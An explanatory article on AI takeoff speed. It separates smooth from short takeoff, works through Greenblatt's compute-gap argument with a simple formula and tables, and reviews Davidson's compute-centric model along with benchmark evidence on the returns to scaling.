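# Smooth but Short AI Takeoff: Whether Scaling Alone Could Bring Superintelligence Soon After Transformative AI

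## What smooth and short mean when applied to AI takeoff

In artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* is the period between the first AI system useful enough to change the economy or scientific research on a very large scale and the arrival of *superintelligence*, a system far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Researchers have debated takeoff for years, and they often conflate whether capability would grow through many small gains or a large jump with how long that growth would take. A takeoff is *smooth* if it contains no single large jump and *sharp* if it does. It is *short* if it lasts about a year or less and *long* if it lasts more.

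Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 online discussion that a smooth AI takeoff could also be short. AI could improve step by step, through more computing power alone, and still pass from transformative to superintelligent very quickly. People easily assume that a smooth takeoff would be long because gradual change sounds slow.

### Compute and scaling

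*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines *compute* as the processing power, hardware and computational capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. A model gets most of its abilities in a *training run*, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. Researchers measure a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, each called a *FLOP*. The totals are so large that people compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten; a 3.3-fold increase is about half an order of magnitude. Running the finished model also takes operations, and this *inference compute* grows when the model reasons at length before it answers.

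*Scaling* means putting more compute into the same basic method, usually along with a bigger model and more data. Forecasters care about it because performance has improved fairly regularly with compute, in relationships called scaling laws. Sarma and colleagues count that regularity among the forecasting inputs that have predictive value.

Algorithms also improve. If a new training method gets the same result from half the operations, a laboratory that adopts it can do with the same chips what used to take twice as many. *Effective compute* includes this gain. It is *physical compute*, the operations that the chips actually perform, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some reference year. A takeoff driven purely by scaling, in the strict sense, has to come from physical compute. If effective compute rises tenfold while physical compute only doubles, the remaining fivefold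 increase comes from better algorithms.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

The system at the start of the interval is usually called *transformative AI*. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Under these definitions, AI is transformative only once it has changed the world. Greenblatt starts the interval earlier, at the first AI *capable* of being transformatively useful, whether or not anyone has used it yet.

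*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, falls between transformative AI and superintelligence. Looser definitions, which are common, put it close to transformative AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by most economically valuable work, and an older survey term, "high-level machine intelligence", requires only that machines can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. At the demanding end, Sarma and colleagues list "top human-expert dominating AI", which matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two forecasters who both estimate the time "from AGI to superintelligence" may therefore be estimating quite different intervals.

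Definitions of takeoff's end point also vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. That is a higher bar than beating the best individuals, so anyone who adopts it will report a longer takeoff than someone who uses the lower bar, even if they agree about the pace of progress.

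Takeoff also differs from *timelines*, meaning how long it will be until a given system exists. One participant in the 2024 discussion compared driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The flight is faster but arrives later. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), a survey by Müller and Bostrom, kept the two questions apart. It asked experts to assume that high-level machine intelligence already existed, then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. In both of the survey's technical groups, the two-year median was 5%. These answers are old and of little use for judging current systems, but the question was framed correctly, since a respondent could give the same answer whether they expected the first milestone in 2030 or 2090.

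Another participant wanted to replace the adjectives with three numbers: years until transformative AI, then until human-level AGI, then until superintelligence. This person's mid-2024 guess was 1.5/1/0.5, and a researcher friend's was 4/2/0.1. The first number is the timeline, and the other two add up to the length of the takeoff, which is 1.5 years for the participant and 2.1 for the friend. The friend therefore expected takeoff to start much later but last only slightly longer.

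### How "slow" and "fast" came to mislead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff involves world economic growth with no modern precedent. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker versions of a technology come first and are already useful.

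The test compares one growth rate with the next, so it can be applied to any period of history by checking whether output ever doubled in *n* years without first doubling in 4*n* years or less. Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, checked estimates of gross world product and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records that far back are sparse, but a "fast" takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be a very rare kind of event.

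For Bostrom, a "slow" takeoff meant decades at least, while for Christiano it could mean a few years of very rapid growth. One commenter in 2024 recalled Christiano's slow takeoff as the industrial revolution a hundred times faster, or roughly a year and a half. A reply put Christiano's expectation nearer five to ten years. Bostrom would have called either one moderate. Matthew Barnett had run into this problem by 2020, when he catalogued the competing usages in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. People would argue for slow or fast takeoff and then, when he asked what they meant, describe something quite different from what he had understood.

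In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon argued against the term "slow takeoff". Raemon had long taken it to mean a takeoff that takes more calendar time, and blamed the confusion partly on the coincidence that Christiano, who popularised the phrase, expected both smoother progress and longer timelines. Raemon weakly expected smooth takeoffs to be quicker on average, because AI systems help to build further AI systems throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. A commenter objected that the smooth route could take longer if the gains don't compound until late. Raemon also worried that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have time. The post proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and included a poll on these and many other terms.

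### Greenblatt's objection and the six worlds

Greenblatt didn't love the terms "smooth" and "sharp" either, because neither describes a duration. He cared most about the time from the first transformatively useful AI to the first system that is qualitatively and generally superhuman. He wrote that a takeoff driven purely by scaling could be smooth while this interval was "short or nonexistent", though he thought an interval of zero was unlikely. He also wanted to know the time between two intermediate systems, one capable enough to triple the labour going into research and development and one that makes top human scientists obsolete. He was tempted to use "long duration" and "short duration" instead, though the names are clumsy.

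Raemon wasn't sure that the distinction mattered, and tried it out on six imagined worlds. Several of them involve *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve the AI systems that come after them:

1. Scaling leads smoothly all the way to superintelligence, with no recursive self-improvement.
2. A mix of scaling, better algorithms and recursive self-improvement leads there smoothly.
3. Progress looks fairly smooth under scaling, as it did in 2024, until recursive self-improvement suddenly changes the shape of the curve.
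4. Progress looks fairly smooth under scaling, and recursive self-improvement then keeps the curve going, but not very quickly, perhaps after a levelling-off.
5. AI never advances smoothly in the first place, and recursive self-improvement then brings an abrupt takeoff in days or months.
6. AI never advances smoothly in the first place, and recursive self-improvement is what starts growth at the pace familiar today.

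Raemon was content to call any world that looked smooth a smooth takeoff. Greenblatt objected that a takeoff by scaling alone could take six months or fifteen years and fit its description on the list equally well. Raemon then partly conceded the point, saying that the time between the first transformatively useful AI and superintelligence might be a key variable, but that the phrase "smooth takeoff, long timelines" perhaps already captured it. By the end of the same comment, Raemon was less confident that it did.

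Greenblatt's answer was that a smooth and short takeoff can still have long timelines. If superintelligence takes an enormous training run and transformative AI takes one about a third as large, both arrive late and close together. In 2024 he thought it pretty likely that a smooth and short takeoff would produce superintelligence before 2029. Someone who made the same forecast in 2000 would have been predicting a smooth and short takeoff with long timelines. This view is natural for anyone who thinks that researchers will eventually find a method that scales to superintelligence, and that the interval between transformative AI and superintelligence will be short with that method, either because the two systems need similar amounts of compute or because compute is still cheap enough to increase rapidly.

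One reader broadly agreed but wanted "long timelines" to mean more than fifty years, because nobody outside the AI world calls five years long. Another found "short takeoff" too easy to confuse with "short timelines". Both complaints are fair, but neither affects the argument.

### The four combinations

Shape and length give four cases. Greenblatt's example supplies the smooth and short one, and Raemon's worlds supply the rest.

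| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Scaling leads to superintelligence, and the first transformative system already needed about a third of the compute | Recursive self-improvement extends the scaling curve at a modest pace, with a plateau on the way |
| Sharp | With no steady progress beforehand, recursive self-improvement produces superintelligence within days | Recursive self-improvement sets off AI progress where there was little before, and the progress then runs at today's pace for years |

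The sharp and long case looks odd at first. Its jump comes at the beginning, and a long climb follows.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (Barnett, 2019) uses older technologies to argue that continuous progress need not be slow. Its example of smooth and long progress is the rifle, which got slightly better every decade. Its smooth but short example is image generation with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. In 2014 these networks made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. No project leapt far ahead of the others during that time, because each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more compute.

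A reader objected that face generation was poor evidence for a quick takeoff because the problem had been neglected until 2014. Once it became a target, the number of papers rose from a few to thousands a year, compute budgets jumped, and researchers made easy gains that had long been available. By contrast, the field already aims at general intelligence. Barnett replied that he had offered the case as an example of progress that was continuous and also quick relative to a human lifespan, not as evidence for anything about AGI. He allowed that there might have been an initial jump in 2014.

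That reply seems right, but it means the example shows only that smooth and quick can go together. The definitions require no more than that, and even here "quick" meant four years. The objection is also useful because it suggests that compute budgets could jump because they started small. This is close to one of Greenblatt's two conditions for a short interval, that compute still be cheap when the first transformative system arrives.

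Greenblatt considers the clock time from AGI to superintelligence the key concept. Barnett thought it mattered less than whether a single project gets far ahead of the trend, because if none does, each new system is only slightly better than the ones people already have for monitoring it.

### Smooth with respect to what?

AI progress can be smooth relative to its inputs and still be abrupt in calendar time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts an "approximate continuity" assumption, under which general capabilities scale fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. If the inputs surge, capabilities can leap from one month to the next without violating the assumption.

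A small model makes the independence of shape and length exact. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), frontier capability is a number $F$ that runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientific ability in every domain (a finishing line somewhat short of superintelligence). It grows according to

$$\dot{F} = \theta e^{\rho F}\,(xK)^{\varepsilon},$$

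where $K$ is total compute, $x$ is the share of it that goes to capability research, and $\theta$ sets how productive research is at the start. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is one half, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace. The value of $\rho$ makes research ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning for the same compute. $F$ never jumps, whatever numbers go in. Yet a larger $\theta$ shortens the trip from 0 to 1, and a large enough one shortens it to any length you like.

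### Predictability and economic impact

Greenblatt thought that people were using one adjective for several properties of takeoff, and he separated them. Two are durations, one from transformative to superhuman AI and the other from *visible effects in the world*, such as much higher growth, to very superhuman AI. Another is whether an explosion of progress could happen in software alone, or whether AI must first improve chips and energy supply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines the software version as a self-sustaining acceleration with compute and human labour held fixed. Smoothness, for Greenblatt, means that many small innovations or continuous increases in scale drive progress, rather than a few big innovations or abrupt changes that emerge with scale. He also listed predictability and "tunability", which is whether developers can produce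 models at every level of capability in between.

Progress can be smooth but hard to predict if the rate of innovation or scaling varies a lot. For example, spending on compute might triple one year, stall for two and then triple again. Capability would never jump relative to compute, but anyone who extrapolated from the first year would get the date badly wrong. Barnett's definition of "continuous" combines smoothness and predictability, since it is based on what one would expect from extrapolating past progress. Another participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that even if a benchmark trend holds perfectly, you can't tell from it at which point AI becomes transformative.

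The link between smoothness and economic impact is even weaker. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in products and from its measurable effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads much faster, so that figure isn't a forecast for AI, but some lag is likely.

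Christiano's test conflates how smooth a takeoff is with how short it is, because it measures takeoff speed by world output. A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* offers a toy model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1, and takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before it began, the total was about 1.01, so output nearly doubled in those four years, just short of what the test requires for a slow takeoff. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the world economy has grown by about 12% in the previous four years. This takeoff counts as fast by a wide margin, although AI output grew exponentially with no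 jump.

Greenblatt preferred to define takeoff by levels of capability for this reason. He doubted, though not very confidently, that the world would see even 25% annual growth before very superhuman AI existed if timelines were short, progress in software alone was enough, and nobody deliberately slowed down.

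## The interval as a compute gap divided by the speed of scaling

If takeoff runs from one level of capability to another, and each level takes a certain amount of training compute, then the length of takeoff is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that transformative AI takes a training run of $C_T$ FLOP, and that superintelligence takes one of $C_S$ FLOP with the same method. The ratio $C_S/C_T$ is the *compute gap*. If the largest training run grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then $t$ years after the first transformative system it will be $g^t$ times as large, and superintelligence arrives when $g^t$ equals the gap. Solving for $t$ gives

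$$t = \frac{\log(C_S/C_T)}{\log g}.$$

The logarithms can be in any base. In base ten, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude to cross and the denominator is the number that scaling covers in a year, so the formula is distance divided by speed.

The interval is short only if several premises hold. Scaling must keep working all the way to superintelligence, since otherwise no value of $C_S$ exists. The compute gap must also be small, or compute must be growing fast at the time. Greenblatt joined these two premises with an "or" because enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. He thought growth might still be fast if the relevant training runs cost less than about $100 billion.

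The length of the interval depends only on growth during it. A decade of rapid scaling beforehand makes takeoff start sooner but doesn't shorten it if growth then slows. With a 100-fold gap and 15-fold yearly growth, the interval lasts 1.7 years. If growth slows to a doubling each year after the first twelve months, the interval lasts 3.7 years.

### Greenblatt's example

Greenblatt gave his numbers in the comments under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He asked readers to imagine that scaling works all the way to superintelligence but takes $10^{34}$ FLOP, and that early transformative AI takes $3\times10^{33}$, so the two arrive only a year apart. He specified "baremetal" FLOP, meaning physical compute.

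The gap here is about 3.3-fold, or half an order of magnitude. To cross it in one year, the compute used in the largest training run must double about every seven months. A laboratory might cross a gap this small without buying more chips, by training for longer. A cluster that performs $3\times10^{33}$ operations in three months performs $10^{34}$ in ten, although training a single model for that long is probably not the best use of the chips.

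Greenblatt offered these figures as an illustration and gave no evidence that either system needs that much compute. The likelihood of such a takeoff depends on the actual compute gap and growth rate.

### Other gaps and growth rates

The table gives the length of the interval for three gaps and three rates of growth.

| Compute gap | Compute doubles each year | Grows 5-fold each year | Grows 15-fold each year |
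|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.7 years | 0.75 years | 0.4 years |
| 100-fold | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000-fold | 13 years | 5.7 years | 3.4 years |

The figure of 15 comes from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which estimates that a year of AI progress at the normal rate raises effective compute about 15-fold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. That estimate includes better algorithms as well as more physical compute, so the right-hand column describes a takeoff by scaling alone only if physical compute itself grows 15-fold a year.

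The interval is shorter than a year exactly when the yearly growth factor for compute is larger than the gap. A 3.3-fold gap therefore requires growth of more than 3.3 times a year, and a 100-fold gap requires more than 100 times a year, far above any rate in the table. So a forecaster who expects takeoff to last less than a year through scaling alone has to believe either that the gap is about tenfold or less, or that compute will grow extraordinarily fast.

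Because the formula uses logarithms, a large error in the estimated gap changes the interval by a limited number of years. An error of a factor of ten adds or removes 3.3 years if compute doubles annually, 1.4 years if it grows fivefold and 0.85 years if it grows 15-fold. But that can still determine whether takeoff is short. At fivefold growth, if the gap is 33-fold instead of an expected 3.3-fold, the interval is 2.2 years instead of nine months.

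The formula counts only training compute, but a model can also do better by thinking for longer. Tom Davidson thinks this could cut the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Longer thinking changes the interval only if it lowers one threshold by a larger factor than the other. If it lowers both by the same factor, both systems arrive earlier and the interval stays the same.

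### Why the absolute amounts drop out

$C_T$ and $C_S$ enter the formula only as a ratio. If, for illustration, the largest training run today uses $3\times10^{27}$ FLOP and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, then on Greenblatt's numbers transformative AI is about eleven and a half years away and superintelligence about twelve and a half. If both requirements were a thousand times larger, transformative AI would be about seventeen years away, and superintelligence would still follow one year later.

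The interval also depends on how much compute transformative AI needs. If superintelligence still needs $10^{34}$ FLOP but transformative AI needs only $10^{30}$, superintelligence arrives on the same date as before, but more than seven and a half years after transformative AI. Two people can therefore agree on when superintelligence will arrive and still differ this much about the length of takeoff.

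However, $g$ may itself depend on the absolute amounts of compute. It is easier to triple a training run that uses a small part of the world's chips than one that already uses most of them. The thought experiment with the thousandfold increase holds growth fixed, but growth might slow once training runs are very expensive.

### Discrete releases on a smooth curve

Compute can grow smoothly while models arrive one at a time. If each generation of models uses ten times the compute of the last, a 3.3-fold gap is only about half a step on a log scale, so depending on where the steps fall, people could see transformative AI and superintelligence arrive in the same model or in successive ones.

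If one generation uses $10^{33}$ FLOP and the next uses $10^{34}$, the earlier model falls short of transformative AI and the later one is superintelligent, so a single release crosses both thresholds. This happens even though capability rises smoothly with compute and a model trained with $5\times10^{33}$ FLOP would have been transformative without being superintelligent. If the generations instead use $4\times10^{32}$, $4\times10^{33}$ and $4\times10^{34}$ FLOP, the middle model falls between the two thresholds. If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the next model arrives 1.9 years later.

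If the steps fall at random relative to the two thresholds, a model lands in the gap about 52% of the time, and a single release crosses both thresholds the other 48%. The interval between the first transformative release and the first superintelligent one still averages a year, but in any given case it is either zero or nearly two years.

Wider gaps don't have this problem. With tenfold steps, two generations always fall inside a 100-fold gap and four inside a 10,000-fold one.

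Tenfold steps are realistic. Redwood Research cites OpenAI's statement that its reasoning model o3 used ten times the compute of its predecessor, o1. Some older steps were much larger. Davidson puts GPT-3's training run at about 300 times GPT-2's. With 300-fold steps, a 3.3-fold gap is about a fifth of a step, so one release would skip the gap entirely about four times in five.

If AI capability is tunable in Greenblatt's sense, a laboratory that fears a jump can avoid such large steps by training an intermediate model first. He called tunability a very weak property, though he noted that some people doubt it. Competition could also make the steps smaller without anyone planning it. If two companies each take tenfold steps and their releases alternate evenly, the frontier moves in steps of about 3.2-fold, so at least one model always lands in a 3.3-fold gap.

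### Davidson's compute-centric framework

The fullest model of this kind appeared a year before Greenblatt's comment, in Davidson's (2023) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The report treats takeoff time as distance divided by average speed and tries to estimate both. Scott Alexander, who reviewed it on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the resulting takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep.

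Davidson measured the gap in effective training compute between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much compute as the 20% level, a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

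For speed, he broke the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent on the run}.$$

Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson then split the spending again, into what the world spends on AI chips and the share of those chips used for the largest run. This split matters a lot in the model because world spending on chips takes years to double, while one company can quickly claim a larger share of existing chips, until that share reaches a ceiling.

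A toy version of the model includes only human investment, with no help from AI. Effective compute at first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold. Once the share of chips stops rising, growth falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold. Over a gap of four orders of magnitude, growth averages about 0.5 a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

A gap of two orders of magnitude takes two to three years, compared with four years at a constant 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The narrower gap takes disproportionately less time because the rising share of chips supplies one order of magnitude in either case, which is half of a two-order gap but only a quarter of a four-order one. Greenblatt's half an order of magnitude would take about nine months, all within the fast phase, if the share still had room to rise. This isn't quite his scenario, because Davidson's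 speeds include better software.

### From the toy model to the simulations

The toy model leads up to the Full Takeoff Model, an economic growth model that *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out mathematically. At each small time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, determines which tasks AI can automate with that much compute, and then updates software, hardware and spending accordingly.

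Davidson's estimate of the length of takeoff rose from eight years to about twelve when he modelled human investment more carefully and added bottlenecks. It then fell to about five when he let AI automate part of research and of the wider economy. The automation of research, which bears on whether scaling alone is enough, makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter in the model.

These figures all use Davidson's best guess for every parameter. He also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the calculation 10,000 times with parameter values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median interval fell to 2.9 years, partly because a low requirement for AGI rules out a wide gap, and because Davidson redrew any set of values which implied that AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy. These two constraints lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The simulations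 also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

Davidson's median requirement for AGI was about $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He knew that many people would find this high, so he repeated the analysis with a median of about $10^{31}$ FLOP.

| Percentile of simulations | Years from 20% to 100%, median requirement $10^{36}$ FLOP | Years from 20% to 100%, median requirement $10^{31}$ FLOP |
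|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 |

The ranges are so wide that the medians alone aren't very informative. Astral Codex Ten notes that the model has sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones, each an educated guess at best. The simulations show which takeoff lengths follow from guesses that Davidson found reasonable, but they can't show that the guesses are right.

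### Why some simulated takeoffs last less than a year

Between 10% and 20% of the simulated takeoffs take less than a year with the higher requirement, and between 20% and 50% do with the lower one. Davidson gives two main causes of these short takeoffs. The gap may be small while there is plenty of room to raise the share of the world's chips used for the largest run, so a laboratory can cross the gap by spending more. AI may also already be doing much of AI research by the time takeoff begins.

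Greenblatt's argument is almost exactly the case where the gap is small and there is room to spend more. Davidson's model assumes that capability rises continuously with its inputs, so all these quick takeoffs are smooth as well as short. But he doesn't say how many would still take under a year if AI contributed nothing to research, which we would need to know to judge the effect of scaling alone.

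His personal forecast gave a takeoff of under a year about ten percentage points more probability than the simulations did. That difference comes mostly from the possibility of a discontinuous jump in capability, which the model leaves out, so it shouldn't count in favour of a smooth and short takeoff.

In Davidson's simulations, the training requirement for AGI matters more to the length of takeoff than any other parameter, including the gap itself. The simple formula misses this because the absolute requirement for the more advanced system drops out. If AGI needs little compute, the gap can't be very wide, because it has to fit between today's largest training run and the one that produces AGI. Training runs will also still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so they can grow quickly. A lower requirement therefore tends to shorten takeoff, and the difference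 of five orders of magnitude between the table's two columns cuts the median from 2.9 years to 1.7.

*GATE* (2025), a later model from the research group Epoch AI, builds part of this link into a parameter. Its "FLOP gap fraction" is the compute gap between automating the easiest task that AI can't yet do and automating everything, divided by the distance from the largest initial training run to AGI, with both measured in orders of magnitude. The fraction ranges from zero, where nothing more gets automated until AGI arrives, to one, where automation advances steadily from current training runs onwards. At the default of 0.52, each extra order of magnitude of compute that AGI requires widens the gap by about half an order of magnitude.

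In the formula, lowering the bar for transformative AI does not change when superintelligence arrives. In Davidson's model, if the requirement for AGI is held fixed, lowering the bar for the earlier system lengthens takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because the weaker systems spend more years speeding up research.

### Davidson's interval and Greenblatt's

Davidson's 2.9 years measures a different interval from the one Greenblatt had in mind. Davidson chose 20% of tasks as a somewhat arbitrary starting point, equivalent to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. He rejected 50% because AI might already be having a roughly transformative impact by then. So the interval probably starts before transformative AI, and it ends at AGI, before superintelligence.

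His best guess was that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. His main reasons were the huge supply of AI researchers that AGI would provide and how fast they would improve software. Growth in physical compute was a secondary reason. His central estimates therefore put the whole period from 20% of tasks to superintelligence at under four years. Greenblatt's interval is some later part of that period, and the model doesn't give its length.

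The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the time from an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of an AGI project, all the way to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 26% chance that this interval lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland estimated 30% and 60%.

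These odds are closer to the quantity Greenblatt cares about, but they aren't odds for scaling alone. In most of the model's simulations, software accounts for the majority of progress towards AGI, and the fastest takeoffs usually depend on AI systems becoming better at choosing which research to do. In some other simulations, that feedback dies out and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more compute is available.

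AI Futures Project also reports that Davidson's model gave a central date for AGI of around 2040 in 2023, but with updated inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected. The update mainly changes when AGI is expected to arrive. It would shorten takeoff too only if the faster growth lasts into the interval itself.

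## How much capability a tenfold increase in compute buys

In Greenblatt's example, a training run 3.3 times as large is enough to get from transformative AI to superintelligence. Whether that is plausible depends on how much more capable models become with more training compute. The best-known scaling laws relate compute to prediction error, not to capability.

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction error falls as a power law in compute over several orders of magnitude. A common form of the law is

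$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of compute removes. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the remaining error, and the next factor of ten removes 11% of what is left. The curve is very smooth, but nothing on it marks the point where a model can do an engineer's job.

Useful tasks have many steps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 10% of steps wrong practically never finishes. With a 1% error rate it finishes 37% of the time, and with a 0.1% error rate it finishes 90% of the time. So one tenfold cut in the error rate turns a useless system into one that sometimes works, and another makes it one you might rely on.

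Prediction error also averages over all the text, including text that teaches the model nothing useful. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Training on more rhymes would keep lowering the model's prediction error but wouldn't make it any better at practical work. Ord suspects something similar happens once a model has been trained on most of the good books and the added data is more Reddit comments.

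Benchmark results confirm that compute and capability are only loosely linked. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews evidence that test scores are noisy, vary from test to test and follow pretraining error only weakly. Models trained with similar compute can differ a lot in reasoning or in following instructions. The paper therefore estimates something close to the best score, rather than the average, that models with a given pretraining budget reach after further training.

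### Test scores

According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP gain about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, they gain about 17 points, with much more scatter. Many of the best models, including o1, are missing from both trends because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

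A score can't rise by 12 points forever, so it helps to work with the odds of a correct answer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They found that ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that answers half the questions correctly would move to 69%, and one at 90% to 95%.

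Models vary widely around this average. Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Because this spread is larger than a tenfold difference in compute, comparing any two models shows very little about the returns to compute. A regression averages over the spread, but its estimate of those returns may still include gains from better data if developers save their best data for their biggest models.

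At the frontier, though, the growth in compute outweighs these differences. The best-scoring model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best at the start, and Mertens and colleagues find that scaling alone can account for the entire rise in the top score. They calculate compute from each model's size and the amount of training text, so we can learn little from their figures about models that improve by thinking for longer.

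### A common scale for many tests

Individual tests soon become too easy for new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting models and tests on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test is an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the test's difficulty, and fits this function to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

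To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size. Within each family they fitted

$$\text{capability} = k\ln(\text{training FLOP}) + b,$$

where $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms. The average value of $k$ was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. That is a bit more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. To cover the whole distance with GPT-4's algorithms would have taken about 500 times as much compute.

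The estimate is uncertain because each family has only four models and $k$ ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 between families, so the gain could be from 0.28 to 0.46 units. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the lowest $k$, which comes from Llama 3.1, but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that $k$ is the same at every scale and didn't have enough data to check.

GPT-4.5 gives a rough test of the figure at a larger scale. OpenAI probably used at least ten times as much compute for it as for GPT-4, and it scores 2.09, a gain of 0.49. This is more than compute alone should have added. But nearly two years passed between the models, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year, so one could have expected compute and algorithms together to add nearly 1. The shortfall may mean that pretraining had begun to yield smaller gains. It may also just mean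 that most of the algorithmic gains of that period went into reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 is not one.

Ability can also be measured by the length of tasks a model can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a skilled human needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared time horizon with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They found an elasticity of 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by $10^{0.454}$, or about 2.8.

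Ho and colleagues also give a formula for converting their capability scores into time horizons. With their average $k$, the formula implies that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 4.2, with a range from 2.8 to 5.5. The two studies agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since both use Llama 3.1 and METR's data.

The returns in the second study seem to level off for the largest models. This is partly an artefact, because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest one. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, a straight line explained 95% of the variation instead of 91%. A line that bends downwards explained 97%. Although the evidence covers four orders of magnitude, it comes from only two model families, so they don't treat it as decisive either way.

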